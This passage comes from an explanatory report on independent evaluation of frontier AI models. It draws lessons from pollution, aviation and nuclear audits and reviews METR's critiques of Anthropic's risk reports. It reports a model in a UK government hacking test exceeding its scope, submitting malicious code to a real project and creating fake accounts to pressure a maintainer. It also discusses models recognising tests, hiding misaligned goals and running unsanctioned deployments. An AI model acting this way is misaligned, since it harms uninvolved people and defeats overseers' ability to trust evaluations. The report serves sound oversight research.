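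The sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the usual one. In the reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings (the "back-checks").
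- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the study, engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

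The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported fewer plants as compliant under the reformed one. Since the same firms responded to different incentives, better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less on average, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. This result is less secure than the one about honesty because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

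The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

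The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own, but that comparison was not randomised. The reforms also depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Two years may be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the engineers who check them.

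### Nuclear plants and resident inspectors

The nuclear industry combines peer review with a strong regulator. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects and grades each plant using teams that include staff from other plants. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their companies compare with others.

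The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Operators believed that a serious accident at any plant could close them all, so each had a reason to care about the others' safety. But peer pressure had limits. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of criticism from the institute achieved little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. American plants became more reliable over this period, but the commission was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

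The commission also stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and bank regulators keep teams of examiners at some of the largest banks. These supervisors see daily work that an annual visitor would miss, but they may come to share the outlook of the people they supervise. For this reason, the commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the finance professor David Beim review its supervision of banks. He found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they oversaw and afraid to speak up.

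Supervisors can also find problems but fail to insist that they be fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

### Who selects, pays, re-checks and compels

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Who re-checks the work? | Who can compel a remedy? |
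|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representatives before the 2020 act | Mainly Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, with incomplete information | The FAA |
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers | The state regulator |
| Nuclear peer review | The operators' institute | The operators jointly | The regulator, through its own inspections | The regulator |
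| Resident nuclear inspectors | The regulator | The regulator, largely from industry fees | The regulator's managers | The regulator |

These answers matter more than whether the checker is formally outside the company. Under the usual system, Gujarat's outside auditors misreported more than a quarter of readings, while some of the representatives inside Boeing recognised the danger.

No single safeguard is enough, either. The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but it did not know about the simulator test or the redesign. It also did not always act on what it knew. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

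### How far the comparison with AI holds

An auditor in Gujarat could measure particles with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have few settled limits like this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent".

Back-checks would still work for test scores. A second team could rerun a sample of a developer's hacking tests on the same model, with the same tools and budget, and large unexplained differences would be a warning. Back-checks would work less well for interpretation, because honest experts can disagree. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could also teach them to conform.

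AI also lacks aviation's long accident record. Two crashes of a new airliner within five months were so unusual that regulators quickly grounded it. A mistaken belief that an AI model is safe could last for years, because most people never attempt the attack that would disprove it. Re-checking is therefore more important for AI, where evaluators can't rely on accidents to expose their mistakes. Even a good safety record isn't complete protection, since the committee's staff believed that aviation's excellent record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

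A more practical difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Slower industries need such safeguards too. On the 737 MAX, a single redesign left FAA officials with an outdated understanding of MCAS. A duty to report important changes would be even more useful in AI, where they happen more often.

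The details of the Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy. Dozens of audit firms took part, enough to make random assignment meaningful. There are few frontier developers and few evaluators who can test their models well, and each evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields where an auditor has to get to know the client. A regulator or an independent fund could still choose and pay the evaluator without assigning one at random. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

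Peer review probably transfers least well to AI. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show rivals their training methods. AI developers also have less reason to help prevent each other's accidents, since an accident at one company might bring its competitors more business.

Of the lessons from other industries, the need for someone with the power to compel a remedy depends least on the technology. But that power is of little use before an accident unless people who know about a fault have to report it. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until Boeing fixed MCAS. Instead, it grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

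## What have outside checks found, and did developers act on them?

An outside evaluator usually can't force a developer to fix anything, so its findings matter only if the developer acts on them or someone else pressures the company. The best-documented case is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions.

### Anthropic's early risk reports

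Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

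METR had received the full text, the internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or cheating in its written reasoning. Google later disclosed that it had applied this kind of penalty by mistake.

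Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. It checked its existing records properly only after METR asked for details, and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its sabotage risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. These totals only roughly measure how much Anthropic's report improved, because METR had added some new issues and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was low, but still thought that the model might have bad aims without putting them into words and might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. It also thought that Anthropic had not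 explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be.

METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

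Evaluation awareness became METR's main objection in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic supplied the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that it expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

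Anthropic's case rested on four general claims. METR accepted three but was "uncertain" about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was not available before release.

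Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR assessed versions from February 11 and March 3, and METR (2026) expected the company to update the public text to match the March 3 version in substance. Some of the exchange did not appear in the public report. METR dropped one objection and softened another because of information that Anthropic had sent privately. Anthropic also told METR about faults in an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said that the published result probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

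In May, METR published a harsher review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered the risk of models automating research and development, which Anthropic again considered very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

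METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to amend the report and also reviewed the planned changes. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

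### Low risk on weak evidence

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" in that report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

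In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. METR based its guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the next model is more capable and the safeguards stay the same, there will be less reason to think it is safe.

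Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version could not have reached this conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses some of METR's earlier concerns. It lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and an appendix covers evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, which METR had recommended in October 2025. Anthropic may have made these additions for its own reasons, and acknowledging that evaluation awareness may be more common does not fix the weakness this creates in the company's argument.

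METR's reviews also covered only the parts of the report on misalignment and automated research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. For eleven months, Anthropic had let contractors use its models without the filters meant to stop the models from helping someone build a biological weapon.

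In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This disagreement could matter more than the agreement about risk, since developers tie many of their promises to thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

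METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in all five rounds of review. Anthropic may have been right every time, METR may have been lenient, or the methods may have been too weak to detect a greater danger. The absence of a catastrophe is equally consistent with all three explanations.

The criticisms may be more informative than the verdicts. METR raised the problem of evaluation awareness in October 2025 and again in March 2026, and it objected in March and May to thin evidence about the limits of models' abilities. Anthropic corrected several smaller faults in that time, but these two problems remained. They may be impossible for any developer to solve with current methods, as Barnett and Thiergart would expect of the thin evidence about limits.

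### Four companies in one pilot

In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the AI agents these companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

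Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could reveal. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

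METR admitted that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, including dislike of its private report, without the public finding out. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew.

Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

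METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies it assesses had influenced the pilot. This need was one reason for the silent exit option, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

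Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is good practice, provided that flattering claims have to meet the same standard. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify from the public's point of view, because a legislator or business customer would especially want to know whether one of the four companies was much more careless than the others. But without these concessions, METR might have had fewer participants, or none. METR also stands by its conclusions.

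### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did in such tests, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the main incident, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

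The institute published its account on August 4, and Anthropic responded publicly and fairly quickly. At the end of that month, the company announced changes to its security and alignment work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and in October it published a detailed study of the British incident.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of its models' behaviour. In July, it had attributed the break-ins during its own tests more to operational failure than to alignment. By the end of August, it attributed those incidents and the British one to poor operational security and two alignment problems. Its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The institute's finding may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic was also studying its own incidents at the time. The company had described both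 alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, so the British test mainly showed how serious they could be.

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had thought its target was imaginary. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently acknowledged that an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so they may have become safer or just better at recognizing tests.

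The case also counts against outside evaluators, because it shows that their tests can be dangerous in the same way as developers' own. A government institute with a strong reputation gave a model without safeguards access to the open internet, and strangers had to deal with the results. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in this kind of test.

Outside involvement can help before the evaluator has examined anything. Anthropic's first search of its test records found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity, as it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

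### How often do companies respond?

The examples so far mostly involve Anthropic, which has let outsiders examine and publicly criticise its risk reports, so they may give too favourable an impression of how developers usually behave. In November 2026, the Belfer Center published a broader study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings.

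The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Most were not warnings of serious danger, so Casper and colleagues narrowed them down:

- 211 were adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 findings met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
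- 154 of those 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

To count as a documented response, a company's action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, and neither would an unannounced fix.

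The figure of 86% therefore combines two things, how often companies acted and how often they gave public credit when they did:

share with a documented response = share acted on × share of those actions publicly credited

Of the 179 significant findings, 25 (about 14%) had a documented response. Companies may have acted on every finding but credited the evaluator only about 14% of the time, or always given credit but acted on only about 14% of findings, or done something in between. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the lack of a documented response does not prove that a company did nothing.

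Companies can have good reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed description of a security fix might help attackers, and a company may already have been working on a problem when an outsider reported it. Some findings came shortly before the study's cut-off, which left little time for a response. It can also be unclear whether an outside finding prompted a change. Anthropic named the AI Security Institute when it announced its changes in August, but it also presented them as a response to the incidents in its own tests, so researchers might reasonably disagree about whether to count them as responses to an outside check.

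On the other hand, companies like to publicise their safety work, and crediting a respected institute with helping to fix a flaw would usually be good publicity. If they were acting on most serious findings, one might expect public evidence of action on more than one in seven. The study could also overstate how responsive companies are, because an announced safeguard may not work. Companies probably fail to respond adequately to many serious findings, but nobody outside them can say how many.

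Governments did not clearly make up for this. Casper and colleagues found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compared evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended adopting those fields' formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. If developers had to reply to each serious finding by a deadline, even if only to explain why they would not act, later researchers would not have to guess what a lack of response meant.

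### Does outside evaluation shield developers?

If developers often ignore outside findings, evaluation might achieve little. It could also do harm by making dangerous models easier to release. An AI evaluator usually has to find a problem and persuade the developer to care about it, so missing evidence works in the developer's favour. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, have to persuade the FAA that a design is safe. An AI company can also tell the public that independent experts examined its model, even if those experts had little time or access.

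METR's May review shows how this can happen. METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but the model was already on sale, and months of public use helped supply the missing evidence. A rule requiring Anthropic to prove its case before release would have held the model back. Instead, the public effectively took part in the experiment that showed the model was safe enough. A reader who saw only METR's overall conclusion would have learned that it agreed with Anthropic, but not that it found Anthropic's argument inadequate.

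However, METR did not take the burden of proof away from Anthropic. The company released the model before the review appeared, and presumably would have released it without METR. But the public would then have had Anthropic's conclusion and no expert statement that the evidence for it was inadequate. The objection is more convincing as a prediction that voluntary reviews will make legislators less willing to require proof of safety. That prediction is hard to test because nobody can observe how legislators would have acted without the reviews.

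A more specific charge is that evaluators lend developers credibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

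Others share some of these doubts. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported concerns about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. The field is so small that a few organisations can have a lot of influence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards (developers' published reports on their models), traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and found that developers had run 68% themselves. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

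Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law and a bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. The suspicion about Anthropic's motives has less support, since the company's own policy favours outside governance of developers. METR's reviews also do not read like the work of an organisation hired to reassure people, although a sceptic could point out that METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time.

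METR's general defence is that it depends on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust METR but does not remove the social ties or METR's need for access.

Cotra (2026) gives a more ambitious reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: evaluators should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks people are too quick to talk about "verifying" developers' claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Publishing the evidence would let outside scientists reach their own conclusions and make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to its clients. Cotra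 worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

This is a good answer to the worry about borrowed credibility, because a company gains less from an evaluator's name when readers can examine the evidence themselves. But in November METR had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic, so readers largely had to rely on its judgement. Cotra acknowledges that companies' trade secrets will prevent complete openness.

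Publishing evidence also does not force anyone to act on it. Cotra accepts this too, and thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally. Cotra and Gyges disagree sharply about how useful METR is today, but neither treats its voluntary work as a substitute for enforcement.

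## Who should evaluate which risks, on a sociotechnical view?

METR and the AI Security Institute mostly examine the same things as developers do: what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and how well the company controls it. If safety also depends on the hospitals, schools and employers that use the model, even honest, thorough outside checks can miss much of the danger, so an evaluator's independence from the developer is not enough on its own.

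### From premises to evaluators

The argument from the sociotechnical view to outside evaluation goes like this:

1. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on how people use it and on the organisations and institutions around it, as well as on the model.
2. A developer sees only part of this, and is itself one of those organisations.
3. The developer therefore cannot be the only evaluator.

For ordinary uses, it is hard to deny that risk depends on context. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world. Weapons are a harder case, but developers' own industry body accepts the claim there too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the same output can be low risk in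 one setting and dangerous in another, depending on factors such as local infrastructure and attackers' behavior. It also reports that automated graders disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu.

Developers also have a limited view of their models' risks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish upstream information, about how a company built and tested a model, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Developers have the upstream information. Much of the downstream information is at the hospital or bank that uses the model, and often nobody collects it. A company with a popular chatbot sees millions of conversations, more than any outsider, but records of those conversations don't show whether users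 followed the advice or what happened next.

A developer's limited view is not enough to rule it out as the only judge, because the developer could buy the hospital's records, hire clinicians and pay for a study of patients. Other people would supply evidence, but the company would still decide what it meant.

The better reason for the conclusion is that the developer is part of what needs evaluating, and more data will not change that. If its managers rushed their staff or ignored bad news, as NASA's did before the Challenger disaster, self-evaluation would leave them judging their own conduct. This argument still needs the premise that nobody should be the only judge of conduct that endangers others. Courts and accountants have long accepted that principle, but it is a moral and practical rule, not a discovery about AI.

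The argument does not show that regulators or private auditors should evaluate the risks instead, because they too see only part of the system and have interests of their own. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that companies cannot credibly grade themselves, but that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design the tests. (Their company, Forum AI, builds such tests.) Auditors can also lack information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor sought data about an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time, which impeded later audits. A law can also require auditors to examine the wrong thing. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, New York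 City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

The argument also doesn't show that developers should stop evaluating. The US government agency NTIA points out in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent ones. Weidinger and colleagues add a reason based on timing, known as Collingridge's dilemma. An evaluation can do most to change a technology's design early on, when there is the least evidence to go on, and the design becomes harder to change as the evidence improves. Developers are there from the beginning, while the people who use a model can only contribute later. The argument therefore supports dividing the work but doesn't settle how to divide it.

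### Ways to divide the work

Weidinger and colleagues divide responsibility for evaluation by their three layers. They give developers the main role in testing capability, and consider the companies that build applications best placed to study how people use them. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study effects on society, which can take years to appear. Everyone has some responsibility at every layer. This division works less well when a developer sells its own chatbot, because one company then becomes the main evaluator of both the model and its use.

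In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider the narrower question of who should design the tests. They first ask who has the necessary skills, money, security clearance and access to the model. Among those candidates, they ask who would work fastest and whose interests fit the public's. They also ask whether a public body could detect a test that did not work. This last question is useful for handling conflicts of interest, because letting a company design a test is safer when others can check it.

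*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a study of nine audit regimes in other industries, recommends a larger role for government. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, while private evaluators would do other work under public oversight. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

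The table applies these ideas to two cases, a chatbot that advises patients and a model that could help someone make biological weapons. The entry on who should design the tests for the weapons risk comes from Thurnherr and colleagues, and the other entries extend the same reasoning.

| Question | Medical chatbot | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The developer tests it, with clinicians judging the answers | Government institutes test for advanced and classified knowledge; the developer tests throughout training |
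| What happens when people use it? | The hospital or application company studies patients and staff | Several independent groups run uplift studies with public funding |
| Do the organisations handle it safely? | Outsiders review the hospital's supervision and the developer's handling of complaints | Outsiders review the developer's access rules, monitoring and security |
| What happens to society? | Health authorities track delayed treatment and unequal results | Governments track attempted attacks and the state of public defences |
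| How much risk is acceptable? | A health regulator, under law | A government answerable to its legislature |

Suppose a hospital puts the chatbot on its website to tell patients whether they need urgent care. The developer can measure how often the model answers medical questions correctly, but it needs clinicians to mark the answers. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that a novice might judge an answer by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it recognised an emergency and expressed the right degree of confidence. A model that does well on written cases may still fail when a frightened patient leaves out the main symptom. The hospital is better placed than the developer to discover such failures and to see whether nurses catch them.

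The result might not hold at another hospital. Like Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to stated conditions, including, in this case, the group of users and the setting. This is sound but expensive, since by their count leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, and each may need new tests.

Thurnherr and colleagues would assign two kinds of biological weapons test to different evaluators. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have a government institute design the test. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns, though, that companies could face a confusing patchwork if every government develops its own standards. Testing how much a model helps someone who uses only unclassified information requires biologists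 more than security clearances. Because there are many uncertain routes to a weapon, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups for this second kind of test, and perhaps require companies to design tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

Neither Weidinger and colleagues nor Thurnherr and colleagues assign anyone to examine how a developer makes decisions (the middle row of the table). This omission is odd, because the best reason not to let a developer be the only evaluator is the developer's own conduct.

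### Who reports on social impacts

These divisions are proposals. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied what developers and outsiders actually report. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of which were entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten representatives of model developers.

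The researchers looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored the reporting on each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

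The gap is large, but the method of comparison favours outsiders. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects, so a source that ignored all of them would not have entered the sample, while a developer's report scored 0 on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the evaluation was. The study is therefore better evidence that developers leave subjects out than that outsiders run better tests.

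Some of the omissions look deliberate. Developers evidently knew how to report environmental cost, but their average score for it fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. An interviewee from a company explained that the environment "has become a touchy subject". Reporting on bias also declined, although it improved in the last quarter of the sample. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%) covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them either.

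This pattern does not match a division of responsibility by layer. Outsiders reported in detail on bias and harmful content, which they can test by using the model, although Weidinger and colleagues would make developers chiefly responsible for such tests. Outsiders struggled with energy use and labour, which affect society more widely, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or whom it hired. It may therefore make more sense to divide responsibility by who has the information. Developers would have to disclose what only they know, and others could test the rest.

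In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Buck expects third parties to produce only a small share of the relevant facts during the most dangerous period, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both jobs. The study by Reuel and colleagues cannot test this for catastrophic risks, because they excluded reports on subjects such as biosecurity.

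### Independent answers to a developer's questions

Lawmakers have become interested in independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or approve to check AI systems against set criteria. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes California as a leader in this whose officials are still struggling with evaluators' conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a technology with so many uses.

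Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but object to the current plans for them, most of which concern frontier companies, their models and catastrophic risks. Under such plans, a formally independent evaluator could still work "largely on developers' terms", because the developers' priorities would shape which questions it asked, what access it had and what counted as evidence. As an example of a developer setting the agenda, they cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model.

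Their main point is that other organisations may need the results of an evaluation more than the company being evaluated does. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A school that buys an AI tutor may learn little from a report on whether the underlying model can help make a weapon. It needs to know whether the tutor makes mistakes in mathematics, whether it works for pupils with disabilities, and whether it helps children learn or does their homework for them.

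Kalkar and colleagues would have someone with expertise in both AI and education evaluate the tutor and give the developer, school, teachers and parents results at different levels of detail. They would not evaluate every use this way. The same model might need an independent check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when it drafts emails.

There is a strong case for paying attention to everyday harms, but the claim that catastrophic risk is a developer's agenda is weaker, since governments and independent scientists worry about it too, and a pathogen would harm people who never bought an AI product. Two of the four authors organise an initiative for testing AI in real-world use, so they have an interest in widening the remit of evaluation, just as frontier evaluators have an interest in keeping it narrow.

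### Evaluators who think alike

An evaluator can also share a developer's outlook without taking its money. Few people are qualified to do this work, and Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same social and professional networks and hold similar ideas about AI risk. This could create a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same things. METR is one evaluator that has disclosed social ties to AI companies.

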